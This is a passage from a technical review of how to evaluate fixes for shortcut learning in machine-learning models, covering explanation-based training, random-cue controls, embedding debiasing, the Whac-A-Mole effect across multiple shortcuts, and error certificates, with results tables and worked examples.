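The four methods in the benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues at DFKI, a German research centre, come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022). Ying and colleagues trained models to answer questions about pictures, using masks of the objects that matter for each question. Their shifted test set has a different mix of question types from the training data. These are their results on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's and the person's importance scores, multiplied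 by 100.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without masks | 71.4 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Object-only training | 71.9 | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Object-removed training | 71.3 | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Outside penalty | 71.4 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Map alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| All four combined | 72.8 | 43.8 | 22.7 |

Map alignment alone raised accuracy on shifted data by 4.8 points, at least as much as object-only training. This conflicts with the DFKI benchmark, where methods that act on attributions gained little. The combination also did best here, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues found that combining methods often greatly reduced ordinary accuracy and did not reliably add their gains together. Both groups tuned each weight separately before combining the methods, so separate tuning cannot explain the difference.

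Different inputs may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The question-answering model used by Ying and colleagues receives a list of objects that another network has already detected, so its attributions assign importance to whole objects. Dembinsky and colleagues worked with pixels, where the gradient can be small on a patch that the network still uses. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may hold only for inputs made of detected objects. Their test shift also changed the mix of questions rather than removing a planted visual cue.

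In each of the three studies, some method improved accuracy under a shift without making the explanations more plausible. The combined method in the table has the highest accuracy, but its explanations are less plausible than those of the model trained without masks.

Ying and colleagues also found that an explanation's plausibility is informative about a prediction's accuracy when the explanation is faithful. They sorted about 4 million predictions by the fidelity of their explanations. Among the most faithful explanations, a prediction was right about 90% of the time if the explanation agreed fully with the person's, and about 12.5% of the time if it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. This could explain why the X-ray study, which did not measure fidelity, found no link between plausibility and accuracy. The finding is also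 consistent with the DFKI result, because Ying and colleagues compared individual predictions, while Dembinsky and colleagues compared networks before and after training. A faithful and plausible explanation makes an individual prediction more credible, but a correction can improve a network while lowering the average fidelity of its explanations.

Tests of behaviour have limits as well. Ying and colleagues measured how accurate their models were with only the important objects visible, how stable they were when unimportant objects changed, and how uncertain they became without the important ones. When they predicted each model's accuracy on the shifted data, ordinary accuracy alone gave a correlation of 0.86, and adding the three measures did not improve it (0.85). Ordinary accuracy would be a much poorer guide where the shortcut disappears. In the DFKI benchmark, a stronger shortcut raised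 ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on shortcut-free data.

### Word embeddings: a bias hidden from its own measure

The same problem occurs without any heat maps. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, a vector, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from the texts they learn from, and several research groups tried to correct this. They measured the gender bias of a word by its projection on a "gender direction":

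$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

A word such as "nurse", which should be neutral, has a large negative projection on a gender direction if its vector lies closer to "she" than to "he". One correction, hard debiasing, edits the vectors so that every neutral word has a projection of zero. Another, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors and concentrates the gender information in a single number that users can drop. Both greatly reduced the measured bias.

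Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiasing had removed gender information from word vectors. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-biased and half female-biased, and had an algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. Random guessing would score about 50% on both tests.

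| Test | Hard debiasing, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of original bias with the bias of neighbouring words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

The baseline for GN-GloVe was ordinary vectors trained on the same texts. Most of the information about words' gender associations survived both corrections. "Nurse" moved away from "she" but stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the corrections left most distances between neutral words unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

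These tests used the most strongly biased words, so they overstate how much gender information remains in a typical word. They also don't show that a program built on the vectors would use that information. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program for screening job applications that could learn to favour men through such words. To find out whether a particular program does, an evaluator would have to change the gendered cues in the applications and see whether its decisions change.

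### Why an optimised measure is weak evidence

In each of these cases, the measure that the correction targeted improved more than the thing it was supposed to indicate. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value as a measure once people optimise it. The reason is a matter of probability. A good score is evidence of success only if it is more likely after a successful correction than after a failed one:

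$$\frac{P(\text{fixed} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not fixed} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{fixed})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not fixed})} \times \frac{P(\text{fixed})}{P(\text{not fixed})}$$

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a correction worked. A model that no longer uses the shortcut passes a test 90% of the time, and one that still uses it passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the correction worked is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20), or 82%. Now suppose the developer trained the model to pass this test, so that a model that still uses the shortcut passes 85% of the time. After a pass, the probability is now 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or 51%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing.

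Failing the explanation check can still be informative if the training also makes a model that no longer uses the shortcut almost always pass. If such a model passes 99% of the time, a model that still uses the shortcut passes 85% of the time, and both were equally likely beforehand, a failure lowers the probability that the correction worked to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.15), or about 6%. An example of a failure is a wrong-reason score that stays high under the explainer used in the training penalty, which means the correction hasn't achieved even its immediate target.

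The same reasoning applies to behaviour tests that the repair has used and to test sets on which a developer has tuned the model.

Developers ought to optimise what they care about, and this does no harm if the measure and the goal are the same. If the goal is accuracy on shortcut-free images, for example, it is sound to train a model to classify such images and then test it on new ones. Problems arise when the measure and the goal differ. A model can have small gradients on a patch and still use the patch, and a word can have no projection on the gender direction and still sit mainly among words associated with one gender. The more the measure differs from the goal, the more the evaluator needs a test that the correction did not target.

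### How to read a mixed result

The evaluator should check that a disagreement is real before interpreting it. Each difference has to be larger than the variation between runs, and the measurements should cover comparable inputs. The patch-free accuracy and the wrong-reason scores for the skin lesions did not cover comparable inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues computed their explanations on ordinary test images, but they also checked the shortcut-free images and found no important difference.

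In the table below, accuracy means accuracy on a test set without the shortcut. Explanations count as better if an explainer that the developer did not use in training assigns less attribution to the shortcut. Behaviour counts as better if predictions change less often when someone edits the shortcut. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results, but others are possible.

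| Accuracy | Explanations | Behaviour | Most likely reading | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | The model relies less on the shortcut and more on valid evidence | New edits by someone who took no part in the repair |
| Better | Better | No better | Some reliance on the shortcut remains, or the edit itself disturbs the model | An edit of the same size to a harmless part of the input |
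| Better | No better | Better | The model has changed and the explainer doesn't show it | The same explainer on a model that never saw the shortcut |
| Better | No better | No better | The model is better at the task but still uses the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut points to the wrong class |
| No better | Better | Better | The model ignores the shortcut but has not learned the valid evidence | Accuracy with only the valid evidence visible |
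| No better | Better | No better | Only the explanations have changed | Hiding the newly highlighted evidence to see whether predictions change |
| No better | No better | Better | The model has become less responsive to its input in general | Contrast sets, whose edits should change the answer |
| No better | No better | No better | The correction was too weak, or the model never used the shortcut | Editing the shortcut for the uncorrected model, then a stronger correction |

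The table has no column for fidelity because fidelity concerns the explanations, not the model. It helps the evaluator decide how much weight to give the second column. With the strongly predictive square in the DFKI benchmark, the combined method improved accuracy, explanations and reliance on the square, so it belongs in the top row. But fidelity fell, so the evaluator should give the new heat maps less weight and base the verdict mainly on the accuracy and behaviour results. The heat maps could not have decided between those two results if they had disagreed.

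## Would different feedback, or none, have produced the same gain?

A corrected model can beat the old one on every test even if the person's feedback didn't cause the improvement. During a correction, the developer usually trains the model for longer, often adds a penalty or new data, and tries several settings before keeping the best. Any of these could raise accuracy by itself.

In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of six methods, the corrected networks differed from the uncorrected one in more than the feedback. Adding counterexamples doubled the training data, so 50 passes through it updated the network twice as many times. For each penalty, the researchers tried weights between 0.01 and one million and kept the one with the best test accuracy. The uncorrected network had no such weight to tune. To find out what the feedback itself contributed, an evaluator has to repeat the procedure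 with different feedback.

### Wrong, empty and incomplete masks

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on the Decoy datasets with three other kinds of mask. Arbitrary masks cover a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from the digit and the grey square. Empty masks mark nothing, and incomplete masks mark half of the correct region. The table shows the change in test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network and averaged over five runs.

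| Method | Arbitrary | Empty | Incomplete | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +3.3 | +1.0 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| GradCAM penalty | −4.2 | +1.8 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| Second-derivative penalty (RBR) | −22.1 | +1.5 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | +17.8 | +3.5 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT | +4.1 | −0.4 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +0.2 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

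CDEP gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so the content of the feedback hardly mattered. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails this sanity check. Its small gain with empty masks suggests that it needs some region to penalise, but that almost any region works. On the clothing images, it gained 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on marking the square.

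The input-gradient penalty passes the check. Its gain was 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 points with arbitrary masks. The 3.3-point gain has a standard deviation of 6.4, so it could easily be chance.

For this penalty, an empty mask is a weaker control than an arbitrary one. If nothing is marked, the penalty is zero and the network trains as if nobody had corrected it. An arbitrary mask keeps the penalty active, so it can test whether penalising gradients helps regardless of where the mask is. For counterexamples, an empty mask presumably adds unaltered copies of the images. If so, the gain of 0.2 points suggests that the extra data and updates did not cause the improvement.

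RBR lost 22.1 points when given arbitrary masks, with a standard deviation of 39.6. Friedrich and colleagues presume that training collapsed and the network guessed, though the large spread suggests that this happened in only some runs. They had chosen RBR's weight of 100,000 using correct masks, and a smaller weight might have prevented the collapse.

Incomplete masks worked almost as well as correct ones for four of the six methods. Counterexamples gained only 6.7 points, because the unmarked half of the square still has the shade that reveals the digit. On the clothing images, HINT gained 21.0 points with incomplete masks but lost 0.1 with correct ones. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that rewarding the right region is too weak to overcome the shortcut there.

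### Random cues for questions about pictures

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran a similar control on corrections that had seemed very successful. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about a picture. Such models often ignore the picture and give the most common training answer for that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and test. For yes/no questions, "no" is more frequent in the training data and "yes" in the test data.

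Two methods had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points by training models to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. HINT penalises a model if it ranks the regions differently from people. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

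Shrestha and colleagues started from a trained model called UpDn and trained it further with each method, using four kinds of cue:

- human cues, which score each region's relevance using people's attention maps (for HINT) or written explanations (for SCR)
- irrelevant cues, which reverse the human scores, so the least relevant regions count as the most important
- fixed random cues, which give each region a random score between 0 and 1
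- changing random cues, which replace the random scores in every pass through the data

The figures are percentages of correct answers on VQA-CPv2, averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
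| Changing random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human cues and 8.0 with random ones. The random scores changed in every pass, so they could not teach the model where to look, yet they worked as well as the human scores. Statistical tests found that every corrected version differed from the uncorrected model, but found no difference between the kinds of cue ($p \geq 0.3$). That alone doesn't prove the cues were equivalent, but the corrected versions differed in average accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

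The researchers attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra training term keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. The model partly forgets which answers were common in training, which helps when different answers are common in the test data. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy on the training data fell by 8 to 14 points. With human cues, accuracy also fell from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQAv2, a dataset where the same answers are common in training and test data. Most of the gain on VQA-CPv2 came from yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2%. On questions with numerical answers, which often require finding and counting objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%.

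Shrestha and colleagues then tested the explanation with a penalty that uses no cues:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

Here $P$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers, $A$ contains the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for this task. The second term pulls every score towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training examples raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about the same as with human cues.

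The results with random cues and with the cue-free penalty are strong evidence that the average gain did not require human feedback. The fall in training accuracy is weaker evidence. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that relied on the picture would not lose so much accuracy on the training data. But any model that stops using a helpful shortcut can do worse where the shortcut still works, as happened with the GradCAM penalty on the clothing images.

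The human cues did have some effect. The rank correlation between the model's and people's importance scores was 0.10 after HINT with human cues, 0.05 to 0.06 with random cues, and 0.01 without a correction. With SCR, the averages were equal, but human cues gave lower accuracy than fixed random cues on yes/no questions (70.3% against 74.7%) and higher accuracy on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number (48.0% against 45.1%). Human cues may therefore have protected accuracy on the more open questions, but it is hard to tell without knowing the variation between runs.

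### Later experiments with better cues

Ying and colleagues included a random control when they tested VisFIS, their combination of four training methods. On the computer-generated scenes, VisFIS raised accuracy on the shifted test set by 7.0 points over ordinary training. It beat a version of object-only training that uses randomly chosen objects, and so needs no human masks, by 4.7 points. About a third of the gain was therefore available without a person. The 4.7-point advantage disappeared when the researchers gave VisFIS random explanations, so they attribute it to the human feedback. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which concerned other methods and another dataset.

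Poor cues may also have hidden the value of human feedback. These models' object detector often misses or misnames what a question is about. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their training questions came with all the relevant information. The usual way of turning human markings into cues selects any detected object that overlaps the marked area, and it picked an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which fewer than half were relevant.

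They added the missing information to the training data and compared each method with the same model trained without cues. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on shifted test questions where the detector had found everything relevant.

| Method | Original training data | Completed data, loose cues | Completed data, exact cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
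| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

Exact cues helped more than loose ones, which suggests that the cues' content mattered, although random cues would be a stricter control. Results were inconsistent on VQA-HAT, a smaller dataset with attention maps and everyday questions written by people. VQA-HAT is closer to the data on which Shrestha and colleagues tested HINT, so their finding still stands for that kind of data.

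### Can a general penalty remove a shortcut?

If regularisation produced the gains on VQA-CPv2, a developer might hope to remove shortcuts without feedback. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies when this works in a linear model, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Some of the features are known to be valid, and the rest are an unsorted mixture of valid features and shortcuts.

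The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights on these unidentified features, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. A third penalty, EYE, combines the two to favour the known features. Causal penalties also use squares, but they penalise a feature more heavily if it seems unlikely to affect the outcome. Hong and colleagues state that L2 and causal penalties are guaranteed not to increase the size of a shortcut's weight, while L1 and EYE have no such guarantee.

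One of their synthetic datasets shows how L1 can make matters worse. The outcome $Y$ depends on two known features, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and two unidentified valid ones, $U_1$ and $U_2$. In the training data, the shortcut $S$ is a combination of three of them:

$$Y = 4C_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2, \qquad S = -\tfrac{1}{2}C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$$

$Y$ therefore equals $4C_1 + S$, so a model can predict the training data perfectly with or without the shortcut. The valid solution puts weights of 1 and 2 on $U_1$ and $U_2$, which gives an L1 penalty of 3. If every feature is rescaled to the same variance, the shortcut solution needs only a single weight of about 2.3, so its penalty is lower. In the experiment, L1 regularization moved all the weight to the shortcut. The predictions then fail on test data in which $S$ is random.

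The guarantee for L2 does not hold as stated. The proof shows that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of weights, but then treats these as the individual weights. Suppose a valid feature and a shortcut have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and their true weights are 1 and 0. With enough data, ordinary regression finds these weights. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.5 changes them to

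$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 \\ 0.31 \end{pmatrix}$$

The shortcut's weight rises from 0 to 0.31, because L2 penalises one large weight more than two moderate ones. L2 does guarantee that the sum of the squared weights will not grow, and here it falls from 1 to 0.33. The proof for causal penalties also doesn't show that the shortcut's own weight will fall, although a large enough penalty on the shortcut alone will push its weight towards zero.

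The researchers' own results also show that L2 can do harm. They varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unidentified valid feature, then measured the mean squared error on test data in which the shortcut was random.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.0002 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.0002 |
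| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.0002 |

L2 reduced the error at the lowest correlation and increased it at the other two. The causal penalty worked every time, but the researchers had specified which feature was the shortcut by setting that feature's assumed effect to 0.001 and all the others to 1. In effect, the causal penalty was the only one that used feedback, and that feedback was correct.

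A general penalty can produce a gain that looks like the result of a successful correction, as on VQA-CPv2, or it can make the model rely more on the shortcut. Hong and colleagues also found that penalties that removed a shortcut from a linear model could fail in a neural network. To find out what a penalty does without the right feedback, an evaluator has to test it that way.

### Designing a fair comparison

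A full comparison has five conditions, all tested on the same shortcut-free data:

| Condition | What the model receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | The starting point |
| Further training | The same number of updates, without feedback | The effect of training for longer |
| Control feedback | The same number of masks, in the wrong places | The effect of the penalty or added data |
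| Label-only feedback | As many new labels as the person could give in the same time | Whether masks are worth more than labels |
| Real feedback | The person's masks | The total gain |

Control masks should match the real ones in size and number. Swapping masks between images is a simple way to do this, but it fails if the shortcut is always in the same place, because the swapped masks still cover it. Control masks should also avoid the valid evidence, because covering it may harm the control model and make the real feedback look better than it is.

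For the label-only condition, the evaluator has to measure how long each kind of feedback takes. If a mask takes 20 seconds and a label takes 5, an annotator can produce 180 masks or 720 labels in an hour. The newly labelled images should come from the same pool as the masked ones, because labels on shortcut-free images would give this condition an advantage unrelated to the type of feedback.

Each condition also needs the same tuning budget and stopping rule. If a developer tries 20 penalty weights with the real masks and only one with the control masks, the real masks will probably look better by luck alone. The evaluator should also run every condition with several seeds, preferably the same ones.

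### Separating the gain due to feedback

Imagine that an evaluator runs each condition ten times and obtains these average accuracies:

| Condition | Shortcut-free accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 60% |
| Further training | 63% |
| Control feedback | 69% |
| Label-only feedback | 71% |
| Real feedback | 78% |

The total gain of 18 points has three parts:

$$78 - 60 = \underbrace{(63 - 60)}_{\text{longer training: } 3} + \underbrace{(69 - 63)}_{\text{penalty itself: } 6} + \underbrace{(78 - 69)}_{\text{content of the feedback: } 9}$$

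Only half of the gain depends on what the person marked. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 9 points is about 7 to 11, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Masks also beat labels by 7 points for the same amount of human time.

This subtraction overstates the value of the feedback's content if the control feedback harms the model. If the control model had scored 50%, the content would appear to add 28 points, more than the total gain. In a real example, RBR gained 20.2 points with correct masks and lost 22.1 with arbitrary ones, a difference of 42.3. The evaluator should then compare the real feedback with further training instead. In the invented example, that comparison gives 15 points, which may include some benefit from the penalty itself.

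The evaluator should also repeat the calculation for each important group of inputs, because equal averages can hide differences between groups, as they did with SCR.

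## Did the correction cause a new fault?

A correction can remove the shortcut a person complained about and still leave the model worse in some way. The model may begin to fail because of another shortcut that nobody corrected, or get cases wrong that it used to get right. Average accuracy can rise even when either happens, so an evaluator has to check for these faults separately.

### Two shortcuts in one dataset

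Waterbirds and most similar benchmarks contain a single shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. A network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The two shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

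In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of 8,000. In the test images, each matches half of the time.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that use labels for one or both shortcuts. GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst, and SUBG discards images until all groups are the same size. A method given labels for only one shortcut is like a person who has noticed only one, although nobody in this study gives feedback on a trained model. The paper reports how far accuracy drops when a cue misleads. The table shows the accuracy in each situation, in percent, calculated by subtracting these drops from ordinary accuracy.

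| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

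With object labels, SUBG raised accuracy from 86.4% to 95.6% on images where only the object is misleading, but lowered it from 82.3% to 32.9% where only the background is. Some of this loss may come from a lack of data, since SUBG makes the groups equal in size, which leaves only about 800 images. GroupDRO keeps all the images and shows the same pattern, with a fall to 64.3%. Li and colleagues named the effect after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole because correcting one fault makes another appear.

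Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this fault, because it measures only the hardest images, where both cues mislead. SUBG scores 30.7% on those images, slightly better than the 28.4% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate accuracy gap for each shortcut.

Methods that guess the shortcut labels have the same problem. JTT trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT collected the mistakes after one pass, accuracy rose to 87.8% on images where only the background was misleading and fell to 82.6% on those where only the object was. With two passes, the figures were 71.3% and 89.3%, so the number of passes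 determined which shortcut JTT reduced and which it made worse.

On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble avoids the effect. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers according to which alteration the input most resembles. However, the developer has to know all the shortcuts.

The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points. After training meant to reduce reliance on texture or on backgrounds, the rise on cartons was 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of each class, so the six-point difference is three pictures. The training hardly changed the watermark's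 effect on accuracy over all classes.

### Why a group can break

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model, which adds up the weights of the cues in an input. In this model, a correction replaces a shortcut with random values in all the training examples, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The model then classifies an input correctly if

$$s_{\text{evidence}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j > 0$$

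Here $s_{\text{evidence}}$ is the weight of the real evidence and $s_j$ that of shortcut $j$. The first sum runs over the uncorrected shortcuts that agree with the correct label in this input, and the second over those that disagree. For a model trained by logistic regression, each weight is $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the share of training examples in which the evidence or shortcut agrees with the label.

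Suppose the real evidence has a weight of 3, the background 4 and a nearby object 2. These weights correspond to cues that agree with the label in about 95%, 98% and 88% of the training examples. A shortcut such as the background can outweigh the real evidence whenever it is the more reliable cue in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also notes that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier.

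| Input | No correction | Object corrected | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues help | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Only background misleads | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = **−1** | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Only object misleads | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| Both mislead | 3 − 4 − 2 = **−3** | 3 − 4 = **−1** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |

Without a correction, the model barely gets inputs with a misleading background and a helpful object right, because the object helps the evidence outweigh the background. Correcting the model's reliance on the object removes that help, and the score on these inputs falls from 1 to −1. The worst score over all groups improves from −3 to −1, but the model now fails on two groups instead of one. Worst-group accuracy is 0% both before and after. If the developer corrects the model's reliance on the background instead,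 the model gets every group right.

In general, correcting a shortcut makes the model wrong on a group if the shortcut was helping there and its weight is at least as large as the group's positive score. The model is right on every group when the evidence outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. In this model, a developer can therefore reach that point with the fewest corrections by correcting the heaviest shortcuts first, and may not need to correct them all.

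Li and colleagues describe the effect as greater reliance on the other shortcut. In the linear model, however, the background has a weight of 4 both before and after the object is corrected, and the correction removes only the support that opposed the background. A wider accuracy gap therefore doesn't show by itself that the model relies more on the background. An evaluator could test this by measuring, before and after the correction, how far the model's log-odds move when the background is changed.

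### Tests on trained networks

Alavi first checked the rule on simulated data, where it differed from the fitted models in 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons. This check is useful because Alavi is the paper's only author and discloses that AI assistants helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments.

The rule might not apply to deep networks, because they are not linear. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. The uncorrected network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on its worst group. Correcting all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

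He then tried every combination of corrections and measured how adding each one affected every group. Of the 512 effects, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the direction the rule predicts. When a correction removed a helpful cue while another uncorrected cue still misled the network, accuracy dropped by an average of 32.7 points.

One of the predictions was that further corrections would not affect groups in which every misleading shortcut was already corrected, but those groups lost 8.5 points. The losses were mostly on images in which the animal was hard to recognise and the remaining shortcuts had supplied the right answer.

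The effect was smaller when Alavi used a pretrained network and more realistic images. To make the images, Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as another shortcut. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Correction | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
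| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Each partial correction lowered accuracy on one group by four to six points and raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points or more. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often each group occurs when the model is used.

A further experiment shows that intervention tests can miss an uncorrected shortcut. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images, changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the network's score found all eight. The worked example has the same problem. If both cues help and someone swaps in a misleading background, the score falls from 9 to 1 but the prediction stays the same, even though the background has the largest weight. This is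 another reason to record changes in the score, and a reason to edit several cues at once.

### Edits that wrongly alter the label

A correction that adds edited examples can cause a new fault if an edit makes the label wrong. Suppose someone uses an image generator to replace the background behind a landbird, and the generator also turns the bird into a waterbird. The image is still labeled "landbird", so training on it teaches the model to rely less on the bird's appearance.

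In the linear model with equally common classes, all groups stay right as long as the share of such faulty edits is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - q}{2p - 1}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of training examples in which the real evidence agrees with the label, and $R$ is the total weight of the uncorrected shortcuts. In the worked example, $p$ is 0.953. Correcting only the background gives $R = 2$ and $q = 0.881$, so the model tolerates up to 7.9% faulty edits. Correcting both shortcuts gives $R = 0$ and raises the limit to 50%. The limit is lower after a partial correction because the model still weighs the remaining shortcut against the weakened evidence.

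The results on the bird images matched this pattern but not the exact limits. When only the background was corrected, making 5% of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the formula had predicted that the model would tolerate 10%. Alavi adjusted the formula for the unequal class sizes and got a limit of 3%, which fits the result. But he made this adjustment after seeing the failure, so it still needs a test on new data. In the cat and dog networks, accuracy declined gradually, without a clear limit.

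Checking a sample of the edits by hand takes little effort and can catch faulty ones. Alavi planted one type of edit that swapped the bird for one of the other class, and an audit found that all 50 sampled edits of this type were faulty. Discarding these edits kept worst-group accuracy at 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the audit.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Alavi also derives a certificate, an upper limit on a model's error that holds with a chosen probability. It applies to any kind of model. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, it is

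$$\text{error on edited inputs} \leq \text{error on ordinary inputs} + \max_t \frac{c_t}{1 - d_t}$$

For each type of edit $t$, $c_t$ is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction, and $d_t$ is an upper estimate of the share that are faulty. Suppose the ordinary error is 2%, background edits change 3% of predictions, and at most 6% of those edits are faulty. The limit is then 2% + 3%/0.94, or about 5.2%.

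The certificate covers only the types of edit that the evaluator tried, applied one at a time, so it gives no guarantee for a shortcut that nobody edited or for two misleading cues together. It also doesn't cover a group in which the shortcut always misleads, because a randomly chosen background will often still match, and these harmless cases lower the average error. The evaluator needs data that the developer did not use to choose the model or the edits, and must not reject valid edits because of what they show or what the model predicts. On the bird images, the limit held in all 20 checks but was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

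### Shortcuts that nobody listed

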